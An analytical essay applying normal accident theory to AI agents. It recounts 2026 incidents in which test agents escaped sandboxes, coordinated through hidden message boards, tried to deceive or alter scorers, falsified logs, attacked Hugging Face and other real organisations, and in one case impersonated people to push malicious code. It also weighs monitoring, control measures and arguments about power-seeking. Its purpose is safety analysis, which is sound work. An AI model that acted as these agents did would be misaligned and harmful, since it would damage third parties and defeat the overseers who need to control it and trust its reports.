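Researchers could test normal accident theory if they replaced the claim that accidents are inevitable with a claim about rates. Leveson and colleagues suggest scoring individual designs instead of whole industries, since two nuclear plants can have very different designs. Suppose researchers scored designs for complexity and coupling before looking at the accidents. If the complex, tightly coupled designs did not have more unexpected interactions than others of similar size, that would count against the theory. Wolf's work on refineries was a step in this direction.

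### What the rare cases leave standing

Perrow's list of system accidents is short, and none of them was a catastrophe. It includes Three Mile Island, whose inclusion Hopkins disputes, several close calls at other nuclear plants, and some accidents in chemical plants, aircraft and ships. Perrow conceded that the disasters people remember, such as Challenger, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez, were avoidable. Downer rightly replies that system accidents are real even if they are rare, but a manager with a limited safety budget should probably spend most of it preventing ordinary failures.

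Perrow attributes organisations' failure to prevent avoidable accidents mostly to incentives, and little to complexity. Owners press for more production, investigators often have an interest in blaming operators, and the public bears much of the harm. He describes a large reinsurance company that made more money by moving premiums between currencies than by reducing losses. It cut back its property inspectors and encouraged them to accept risky properties, because these brought in more premiums. The company still profited, but the public suffered more fires and explosions.

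Sagan added that people in risky organisations have limited time and attention, and that rival groups protect their own interests. In the nuclear weapons system, these interests made training ineffective and often kept people from learning from accidents. Perrow welcomed this as another reason accidents are inevitable. Hopkins objects that such additions replace the theory instead of expanding it. He has a point, because a coal mine or a dam can have the same problems, and new laws or incentives can reduce them. *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes the message of Perrow's book as compelling as ever, but notes that critics have found its technological determinism too restrictive.

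Perrow also conceded that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have found ways to become more linear or looser, and that nuclear plants might do so too. If the chance of an accident keeps falling, as in the example of the plants that cut it by a tenth each year, an accident may never happen. Perrow's worry then applies better to a whole society than to any one system, because people keep building new risky systems while they improve the old ones. He thought risky systems had grown in number and size, and that competition was pushing owners to run them hotter and faster.

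His diagnosis is useful even if accidents are not inevitable. Engineers can search any design for places where operators would understand too little and have too little time to respond, then simplify the connections or add time there. They can do this without knowing what the first failure will be.

The case for abandoning some systems requires only that the worst outcome would be intolerable and that nobody can show it to be sufficiently unlikely, not that an accident is inevitable. Experience alone can rarely show this. To be 95% confident that a plant's yearly chance of catastrophe is below one in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 plant-years without a catastrophe, which 400 identical plants would take 75 years to accumulate. Until then, they have to rely on analysis, which is least trustworthy for systems they do not fully understand.

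How much risk people should accept is partly a moral and political question. The physicist Alvin Weinberg called such questions "trans-scientific", because scientific evidence is relevant to them but not enough to answer them. Perrow suggested measures short of abandoning such systems, such as making plants smaller, moving them away from cities and making owners pay for the risks they create. In 1981 he proposed that every propane truck in a city carry enough insurance to cover the cost of blowing up a few office and apartment buildings. If the owner could not find affordable insurance, the truck would have to take another route or carry less gas.

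Abandoning a system is easier to justify when there is a good substitute. Perrow pointed out in 1981 that nuclear plants produced about 12% of American electricity, while other power stations had more than twice that capacity standing by for peak demand. He did not count the harm from running those stations more often, and many of them burned coal or oil.

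## AI agents as parts of complex systems: the theory and the 2026 incidents

Trouble can spread through a financial market faster than anyone can understand it. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Automated trading programs made the crash much worse by following narrow instructions, although none of their owners wanted a crash. AI agents can do far more than those programs could, and in July 2026 several hundred of them broke into another company's computers during a test that was supposed to be sealed off.

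### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

The official account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company set its selling program to target 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

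High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell very quickly, bought many of the contracts at first. When too few other buyers appeared, they began reselling the contracts to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

The sell program could not distinguish this trading from real demand. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day, so a program selling a fixed share of the volume would sell nearly eight times as fast. The program's sales had led traders to deal with one another, and those deals could in turn speed up its sales.

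Mother Jones (2010) quotes the report's finding that prices fell by more than 5% in the last four and a half minutes. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders were less than 1% of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they were nearly back to their earlier level. The pause was a designed buffer, but it worked only where the exchange had installed it, and some shares and funds traded elsewhere kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

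Kirilenko and his co-authors conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and buyers were already scarce when the large sale began.

The crash fits Perrow's idea of an unplanned interaction. As in the Amazon outage of 2025, the programs involved apparently did what their owners intended. But the crash was foreseeable, because anyone who asked what the sell program would do if the buyers disappeared could have seen that it needed a price limit.

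### How AI adds complexity and coupling

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Viewpoint*, applied Perrow's theory to AI. They argue that AI systems are already highly complex and that, as they spread, different algorithms will interact directly and become tightly coupled, with an unpredictable capacity for harm. They think a normal accident will eventually happen. Like Perrow's own prediction, theirs is hard to refute because it has no deadline. The claim that AI increases complexity and coupling is easier to examine.

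The sell program's rule fits in one sentence, but nobody writes such a rule for an AI model. Developers train the model on examples and reward it for good results, and they find out what it does in an unfamiliar situation mainly by trying it. An engineer may therefore be unable to predict reliably what this part of a system will do if its usual supply fails.

An agent can also create connections that no designer planned. A pipe carries one substance between two places, but an agent that can browse the web and run commands can pass information between any two systems it can reach. Twenty systems connected in a chain have 19 links. An agent with access to all 20 can connect any of the 190 possible pairs.

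Agents tighten coupling because they act within seconds, at any hour, and one agent's output can immediately become another's input. People can slow this down by requiring approval for each step, but that uses up much of the time the agents were meant to save.

Many organisations also use the same few models, which makes each model a common-mode connection. If three independent reviewers each miss a tenth of dangerous actions, all three will miss only one in a thousand. If the reviewers are three copies of one model, they may all miss the same tenth, in which case the second and third copies add almost no protection.

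Agents could also make some systems easier to control. At Milford Haven, for example, an agent that quickly traced the flood of alarms to one overfilled vessel would have given the operators time to act. Whether agents help or harm depends a good deal on what people allow them to do.

### Agents as operators

Software companies keep engineers "on call" to repair failures at any hour. Boris Tane proposes that AI agents respond first and call a person only for problems they cannot solve, and he has started a company based on this idea. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some companies to do this and thinks the agents will often succeed.

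He worries about the rest. According to Ashby's law, a principle of control theory, a controller must be more complex to handle more states of the system it controls. An agent that can repair almost anything must therefore be very complex, and its behaviour will be hard to predict. Tane assumes that an agent facing a problem beyond its ability will call for help. Hochstein expects that one day the agents will instead keep attempting repairs and make the problem worse. The engineers who step in will have to understand both the original failure and everything the agents have done since, and they may have to work against agents that are still attempting repairs.

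Suppose a failure becomes irreversible after 60 minutes and engineers need 30 minutes to diagnose and fix it. If agents first work on it alone for 40 minutes, the engineers will finish 10 minutes too late, even if the agents have changed nothing. If the agents' changes make diagnosis and repair take twice as long, the engineers will finish 40 minutes too late.

The scenario extends Bainbridge's argument about automation. Engineers who supervise agents would get only the problems the agents failed to solve, and would have less practice because the agents handled the ordinary ones.

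A reader of Hochstein's post replied that agents might sometimes save a system that would fail before a person could respond. This is fair, since some failures in computer networks develop within seconds. Another reader worried that agents would restart failed services again and again without anyone finding out why they failed. Bainbridge's controllers masked a leak in a similar way, by letting in more water.

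Hochstein gives no example of such an incident, so his argument is a forecast. A company could reduce the danger by limiting how many repairs an agent may attempt before it has to call somebody, provided the agent keeps to the limit. Hochstein doubts that agents will behave like sensible colleagues because of the Hugging Face incident. He writes that anyone would call it unreasonable if a teammate had used unknown security flaws to get past internal controls and finish a task.

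### Experiments with groups of agents

Groups of agents can also cause trouble even when each agent does its own job well. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 such risks in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. They fixed the rules of each simulation and defined failure beforehand. They ran every condition several times, keeping the agents' roles and instructions the same and changing only how the agents interacted, such as which agents could communicate with each other.

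In one simulation, several agents competed for a small supply of cheap, fast processors to run their computing jobs. An agent could pay a fee to guarantee its place in the queue. The researchers varied the fee and recorded how often a few agents captured the cheap processors over the whole schedule. Two agents could fast-track each other and delay the rest without any explicit agreement. This left the other agents with slow or unaffordable processors, and some jobs remained unfinished.

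Warnings and instructions to behave fairly often did not stop agents from exploiting the queue. The agents could continue as long as it benefited them and nothing in the simulation prevented it. This supports Leveson's view that somebody or something has to enforce a safety constraint, and that stating it is not enough.

Other simulations tested whether agents would correct one another. In repeated discussions, groups drifted towards the majority's view even when the moderator started with the opposite view. When the researchers gave one agent the status of an authority, other agents abandoned plans that met the required standards and adopted its position. A company that adds agents as extra checks may therefore get less redundancy than it expects, because the checkers influence one another.

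Agents did well when people gave them very clear assignments, which they followed, or very vague ones, which they worked out for themselves. They did worst when people only partly specified their roles, because the agents' own adjustments clashed with those roles.

The queue experiment shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be in a real company. A rule that lets agents buy priority almost encourages some of them to monopolise it. Still, the result differs from Perrow's typical accident, because no part had failed and each agent was performing well on its own objective.

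### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents run by the AI company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. On the same day, METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research.

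The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

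Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a store of software packages. Agents in different sandboxes used the same store. Its makers had not designed it to hide one user's activity from another, so it connected the sandboxes in a way that nobody had planned.

Agents had begun using it two months earlier. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the alert to the test and saw that agents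 were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Heavy activity by the agents made the store unavailable late on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had taken control of the store and shut it down. OpenAI removed a shared password from new work, blocked the vulnerable parts of the store and restricted the requests agents could send it. The tests resumed on 7 July.

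On 8 July agents created a new message board in the store by a different method. According to METR, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them used the main board over the next five days. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 60 per agent. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of those discussed on the board but only 22% (198 of 898) of those in ExploitGym, so the agents that took part were not a random sample. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had a task that was impossible because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not give them access.

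Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the secret codes that served as answers. They did not simply submit them, because they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each code and reject any obtained by cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included that check in its version of the test, so the codes would have passed. Like the crew at Three Mile Island, the agents were acting on a false belief about the system.

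Hundreds of them then worked on ways to deceive or alter the scorer. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt at the task but would inform the others.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day, after the same agent found a weakness in the company's systems, hundreds of agents dropped other projects and joined in. Over 90% of the 533 agents that were then active and had been on the board for at least four hours joined quickly, and about 700 agents took part altogether. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one machine to having administrator access to several groups of machines.

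METR concludes that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI says they were trying to find the solutions. METR's account explains more, since many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. It draws on their "chains of thought", the text a model produces while working out what to do. There, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because it might help the others cheat and because they were inclined to help their "peers".

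Activity dropped sharply around the start of 12 July, when many runs ended together for reasons METR could not explain. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July, after a separate alert.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 full records of agents' runs, far more than they could read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also could not question the main model. Their automatic searches used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. This may be a common-mode weakness, though METR says the searches missed evidence mostly because the runs were complex.

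The two reports also seem to disagree about the records. METR found that agents had falsified a small part of at least 96 records, about 7% of them, apparently to test a method for deceiving the scorer. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The reports may be referring to different logs. METR describes one record in which the displayed result does not match the displayed command, so at least some records that an investigator might rely on were false.

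### Failures, interactions and goals

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their tasks. The contributing facts can be sorted into finer categories.

| Contributing fact | Type of cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The package store had unknown security flaws | Component failure | It did not enforce limits it was supposed to enforce |
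| Some tasks had no valid solution | Component failure | The test was faulty, and its makers could have found this out task by task |
| Staff let the test continue on 27 June | Component failure | Perrow counts operators and procedures as components |
| Agents in separate sandboxes met through the store | Unplanned interaction | A shared supply connected parts that were meant to be separate |
| The main model's training overlapped with the first message board | Unplanned interaction | A fault in one activity affected how agents behaved in another |
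| An agent whose internet access was refused found another route | Goal pursuit | It changed its means when one was blocked |
| Agents attacked Hugging Face for clues about the scorer | Goal pursuit | They chose the action for its expected effect on their scores |

The new message board of 8 July looks like a response to OpenAI's repairs, but the agents that built it were new runs and may not have known that an earlier board existed. OpenAI found that agents had learned to use improvised channels during training, because cooperation had sometimes earned them a reward, so the new runs may have just been repeating what they had learned. The agent that OpenAI's network controls blocked on 9 July is a clearer example of a response to an operator's controls, because it met the obstacle itself and got past it the same night.

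Applying Hopkins's test from Longford means removing one condition at a time. If every sandbox had had its own package store, the agents could not have organised as they did. If every task had been solvable, far fewer agents would have looked for help. An ordinary program given an impossible task would have reported an error, or repeated the same attempt until somebody stopped it. All three types of cause therefore seem to have been necessary, but this leaves open whether goal pursuit makes the loss of control different in kind.

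Speed also mattered. The agents gained wide access in 13 hours, but OpenAI did not learn of its part in the attack until nine days after it began, so even a much faster response might have failed.

OpenAI's use of the word "rare" is less convincing, because agents had already left each other notes in May, during training on tasks unrelated to security, and similar behaviour appeared in a British government test in the same month as the attack.

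### The British test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests what new AI models can do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, made by the AI company Anthropic, took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%).

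The percentages make the difference between the models look more certain than it is. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's continuous effort, and AISI does not treat them as separate incidents. That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to urge the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody questioned the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, and it found no resulting harm.

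AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem unsolvable without going outside its limits. As at OpenAI, an impossible task probably encouraged agents to look for other ways to complete it. But AISI reports that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution, so correct instructions would not have prevented all of it.

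One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. This happened at a different laboratory, without OpenAI's package store, which suggests that removing one shared store will not stop agents from finding one another, because any public website can serve the same purpose.

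### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that agents broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The agents had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments.

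In four runs, an imaginary target company had the same name as a real company's website. The agents could not easily reach the imaginary company, so they attacked the real one and obtained credentials and access to a database. In a fifth run, an agent published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. In the sixth, an agent scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

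Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and there is good evidence for that view. The agents treated real companies as part of an exercise because of a wrong connection and a false statement in the instructions, and the model in the sixth run stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real.

But the wrong connection explains only part of what happened. In the four runs against the same company, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. The agent that published the malicious software, running Mythos 5, first noted that doing so on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. To publish the software it needed an email account, which required a telephone number. It failed to find a free number, then failed to obtain money for one, and finally found an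 email provider it could use. Anthropic says that the lengths it went to fell short of ideal behaviour. An agent can start on the wrong path because a component failed and stay on it because it is pursuing its goal.

Anthropic's rate was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, compared with one in 12 at AISI. The two rates measure different things because AISI's agents all faced one hard challenge with an open internet connection, while Anthropic searched a large collection of runs from many tests. Anthropic's review is valuable because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong, which allows the kind of comparison that Perrow found missing from accident investigations.

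In all these incidents, the agents worked without some of the safeguards on the versions that companies sell. OpenAI later estimated from its own preliminary results that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym with its usual instructions and software around the model. This estimate is no reason to think tests are safe, because companies deliberately switch safeguards off for them.

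### Warnings that looked ordinary

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment (the effort to make models act as people intend) as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people come to accept warning signs because nothing terrible has followed them so far. This partly fits OpenAI, whose staff constantly dealt with models that cheated in training and tests, usually by looking up answers on public websites or in older versions of files. Staff used to such behaviour may have been no more alarmed by an agent leaving notes in a package store than the operators at Three Mile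 Island were by the hot drain pipe.

The events of early July fit the explanation less well, because OpenAI did respond to the takeover of its package store. It shut the store down on the day it found the damage and reported the flaw to the store's developer. But it treated the problem as a component failure. The repairs it describes all concerned the store and the agents' access to it, and two days later it restarted tests with agents that were still inclined to look for ways around obstacles. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand why the message board mattered, although the responders had described it on 27 June. As with the memo about Davis-Besse, people in one part of an organisation had information that people elsewhere needed.

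Perrow's defence that warnings stand out only in hindsight applies to the note of 12 May, which was one text among millions. The defence is much weaker for the events of 5 July, when responders knew that agents had taken administrator control of a company system.

AISI's lapse is closer to what Vaughan described. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, less capable models, and it admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The decision gradually became unsafe as the agents grew more capable under the same test conditions, though nobody there broke a rule or overlooked an alarm. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, and neither the company nor the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed them.

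Most of the remedies loosen the coupling or give people better information. OpenAI removed the package store from the agents' environment. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Its general security monitoring detected the activity of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier.

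OpenAI also plans to have automatic monitors read the agents' chains of thought. Reading them in July would have revealed a great deal, because the agents wrote openly about cheating. According to METR, they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even while they falsified records of their actions. The monitors will be less useful if later models stop writing down their plans, or if a monitor has the same weaknesses as the model it watches.

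## Whether goal pursuit makes loss of control different in kind

Commentators disagree about what kind of event the attack on Hugging Face was. The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) classifies it as a normal accident, Perrow's term. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that very basic engineering practices would have prevented it. She also argues that talk of autonomy and intent gives the company an excuse. OpenAI wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed" and called for more work on alignment as well as better security.

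If goal pursuit only adds complexity, the remedies that work for refineries and networks should also work for AI agents. If it makes loss of control different in kind, some of those remedies will fail, and operators need to know which ones.

### The case for a difference in kind

Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and hard to stop from spreading, writes Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, but it isn't trying to spread. An AI system that sought power would be trying, and it might be better at this than the people who had to contain it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same comparison with oil spills. The argument runs roughly as follows:

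1. People contain most hazards with barriers, such as walls, valves and access rules. A barrier that holds today will hold tomorrow if conditions stay the same.
2. A goal-directed system chooses actions by their expected effect on its objective.
3. A barrier makes the route it blocks less useful, so the system switches to another. The barrier has changed what the system does next.
4. Most objectives are easier to reach with more resources, fewer restrictions and no interruptions. The operators' efforts to regain control can therefore become further obstacles for the system to get around.
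5. A system that can predict how its operators will react can also influence what they see, for example by behaving well during tests.
6. The operators therefore face something more like an opponent than a disturbance, and methods designed for disturbances may fail.

The claim that a barrier changes the system's next action follows almost directly from the definition of goal pursuit, as long as another route exists and the system can find it. The claim about resources and interruptions is less certain. In an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, even without any wish to survive, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. But a system with such a reason may not act on it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the mathematical proofs of power-seeking concern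 ideal decision-makers in particular models. The proofs do not show that a trained system will behave the same way.

The incidents of 2026 are some evidence that trained systems sometimes seek things only because they help with a task. In Anthropic's test, the agent that tried to obtain money to pay for a telephone number had no other use for the money than to further its task.

In a thought experiment from *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), people build a powerful robot that tends to seek power and tell it to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could rub out the chalk and leave, or it could manipulate its overseer into withdrawing the rule. Real barriers are usually stronger than chalk, but passwords and approval steps also depend on people and software that an agent may be able to influence.

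Carlsmith draws two further contrasts with ordinary technology. Engineers testing an aircraft or a nuclear plant know that it is not trying to look safer than it is, but they could not assume this about a capable agent. Errors may also do more harm. A fallen bridge does limited harm, while an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory gets harder to contain as it spreads, and he thinks a power-seeking system would be more like the virus. Boilermakers learned a great deal from explosions, but people would have less chance to learn from their mistakes with a system that became harder to stop after each one.

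### Three barriers and a million attempts

Suppose three independent barriers stand between a process and the outside world, and each fails once in 100 challenges. All three fail together once in a million. After a million independent challenges, the chance of at least one breach is:

**1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%**

This describes a process that doesn't learn, such as repeated pressure surges against three safety devices. A surge gets through only if all three fail at once.

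A process that learns can get past barriers one at a time if it remembers how it passed each one and starts its next attempt from there. With three barriers and a 1 in 100 chance of passing the next one on each attempt, it needs 100 attempts per barrier on average, or 300 in total, and has a 99% chance of passing all three within 840 attempts. It can need fewer if it also learns from failed attempts. If each barrier has 100 possible weak points, only one of which is real, a process that never tries the same one twice needs about 50 attempts per barrier on average.

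Perrow would object to the word "independent", because barriers often share a power supply, a budget or a designer. If a shared fault disables all three barriers once in 10,000 challenges, even a process that learns nothing gets through about a hundred times sooner than it would if the barriers were independent.

| Process | Average attempts before a breach | Time at one attempt a second |
|---|---|---|
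| Learns nothing, independent barriers | 1,000,000 | 11.6 days |
| Learns nothing, barriers with a shared fault | about 9,900 | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| Remembers each success | 300 | 5 minutes |
| Also never repeats a failure | about 150 | 2.5 minutes |

Much of the gap between a million attempts and 300 therefore disappears when the barriers share a fault, even if no goal is involved. But an agent can also look for the shared fault, whereas the fault helps a pressure surge through only if it happens to be present. An administrator's password that opens all three barriers is more useful to the agent than a separate way past each.

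The example favours the intruder, because it can fail without penalty. If the operators shut the process down for inspection after its tenth refusal, the process that remembers its successes has only about a one-in-5,000 chance of getting through before then. This limit protects the operators much less if many agents share what they learn. A thousand agents with ten refusals each can make about 10,000 attempts, and they need only a few hundred. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a message board where they could share results like this.

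### The case for a difference of degree

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is a tool people can keep under control by mostly familiar means. They think the danger depends on a system's power to change its surroundings, not on its intelligence. They would therefore concentrate on keeping AI from gaining dangerous power, whereas people who fear superintelligent AI tend to assume that a capable system will gain power anyway and so concentrate on giving it good aims.

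Narayanan and Kapoor take many of their methods from computer security and from system safety, Leveson's field. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. Engineers can also make its actions reversible and have it enter a safe state when it malfunctions. They can install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit, like the ones regulators introduced for trading after the Flash Crash. Simpler, more reliable AI systems can supervise more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without looking.

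They also think that dangerous systems will fail early. A robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusted it with something important. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", because developers can examine a system from the inside and use other AI systems to help detect it. An agent that escapes and copies itself would be a case of misalignment, and they consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. Their essay excludes military AI and describes the range of outcomes they consider most likely.

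Their view had changed little by May 2026. That month they published an essay on the drawbacks of extraordinary government intervention, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). One of their critics, the AI Futures Project, disputes in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that control without alignment is enough.

The events of July 2026 count against some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions. Their argument that dangerous systems fail early depends on the tests happening somewhere safe, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. Carlsmith had described this possibility in 2021 and called it "unintentional deployment". Narayanan and Kapoor also expected that agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the open world. OpenAI's main model may not fit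 that description exactly, but its agents were effective enough to break into another company. The incident supports their remedies, such as tighter limits on what an agent can reach, better than it supports these predictions.

A second argument for a difference of degree is that goal pursuit is not new in dangerous systems. A thermostat holds a temperature, a process controller holds a level, and a firm tries to produce as much as it can. Steamboat crews who wanted more speed overloaded their safety valves, so in 1852 Congress required a valve in a locked case. The lock was a barrier against people who would look for a way around it. Owners could deceive as well, since many inspections under the 1838 law were fraudulent. Whatever the cause of a disturbance, control room operators face the same problem of confusing information and too little time.

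Carlsmith partly anticipates the comparison with firms. He notes that human abilities limit what a company can do and that human values guide it, and neither need be true of a group of AI agents. Crews who held down a safety valve risked being hurt if the boiler exploded, which must have discouraged some from doing it. An agent faces no such risk, so it lacks that deterrent unless its developers find a substitute.

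### Goal pursuit comes in degrees

Systems that respond to their surroundings range from thermostats to capable agents. Carlsmith reserves the term "agentic planning" for systems that use a model of the world to make and carry out plans for an objective. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, qualifies, but thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not. AlphaGo's model covers only the board, so it cannot plan for the possibility that its opponent will unplug it. Carlsmith says that a planner has "strategic awareness" if its model is broad enough to cover such questions, including what would happen if it tried to stop people turning it off. He adds that strategic awareness is also a matter of degree.

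One practical way to grade how strongly a system pursues a goal is to block what it is doing and watch how it responds. A program that retries a failed request repeats the only action it has. During the 2025 outage, the AWS support site switched to another region, an alternative that its programmers had prepared. When OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent on 9 July 2026, the agent found a route that nobody had prepared for it. The agent in AISI's test went further by disguising its earlier activity, an action aimed at the people who might stop it.

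A process can get around a barrier even without planning. Carlsmith quotes an account of an experiment by Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast a population of simulated organisms reproduced. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms soon evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. Ofria then randomised the test conditions to make them hard to recognise. The organisms evolved to vary their behaviour at random, so that some passed the test and reproduced quickly afterwards.

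None of these organisms had a plan. Mutants that happened to behave in the right way survived, and the rest did not. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics by the same process, and Carlsmith accepts that pathogens and computer viruses are closer to his subject than nuclear contamination is. The argument for a difference in kind is therefore wrong if it assumes that only a system with a goal can respond to a barrier. Planning adds speed and foresight. Evolution needs many copies and many failures, while a planner can prepare for a barrier it has not yet met.

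A difference of degree can still have consequences as large as a difference in kind. In the cascade model, a small rise in R past 1 lets some cascades keep growing. Something similar may apply to agents. Operators who can close one route a day stay ahead of an agent that finds a new one every week, but not of the same kind of agent when it finds a new one every hour.

Sienicki and Sienicki call the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can control the "capability–control gap". They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the gap is a way of thinking about the problem and can't yet be measured. There is some indirect evidence that control lags behind capability. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes exercises in April and June 2025 in which people worked through a loss-of-control scenario at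 an AI laboratory. It concluded that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind the capabilities of current models and those expected soon. The results of such exercises depend on the scenario their designers choose, but OpenAI also took nine days to discover its part in the Hugging Face attack, which suggests a similar lag in monitoring.

### A boiler, a refinery, a network and an agent

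Four questions help to separate what is new about agents from what is familiar.

| Question | Steam boiler | Refinery | Computer network | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the disturbance change course when somebody blocks it? | Only along physical paths | Only along physical paths, or as its controllers direct | Only as its programs direct | Yes, and it may find a route nobody listed |
| Does it end when its energy or input ends? | Yes, once the stored heat is gone | Yes, but fuel already in the pipes can burn for days | Not when the trigger ends, but when the load falls far enough | Yes, if operators find and stop every run, but its messages and stolen passwords remain |
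| Would a full picture of the system's state be enough for control? | Usually, for a crew that understands steam and metal and has time to act | Usually, if there is time to act | Usually, if engineers can still reach the computers | Not always, because its next action depends on what the operators do |
| Do slack and decoupling help? | Yes, until the metal tears | Yes | Yes | Decoupling does, but extra time can help the agent too |

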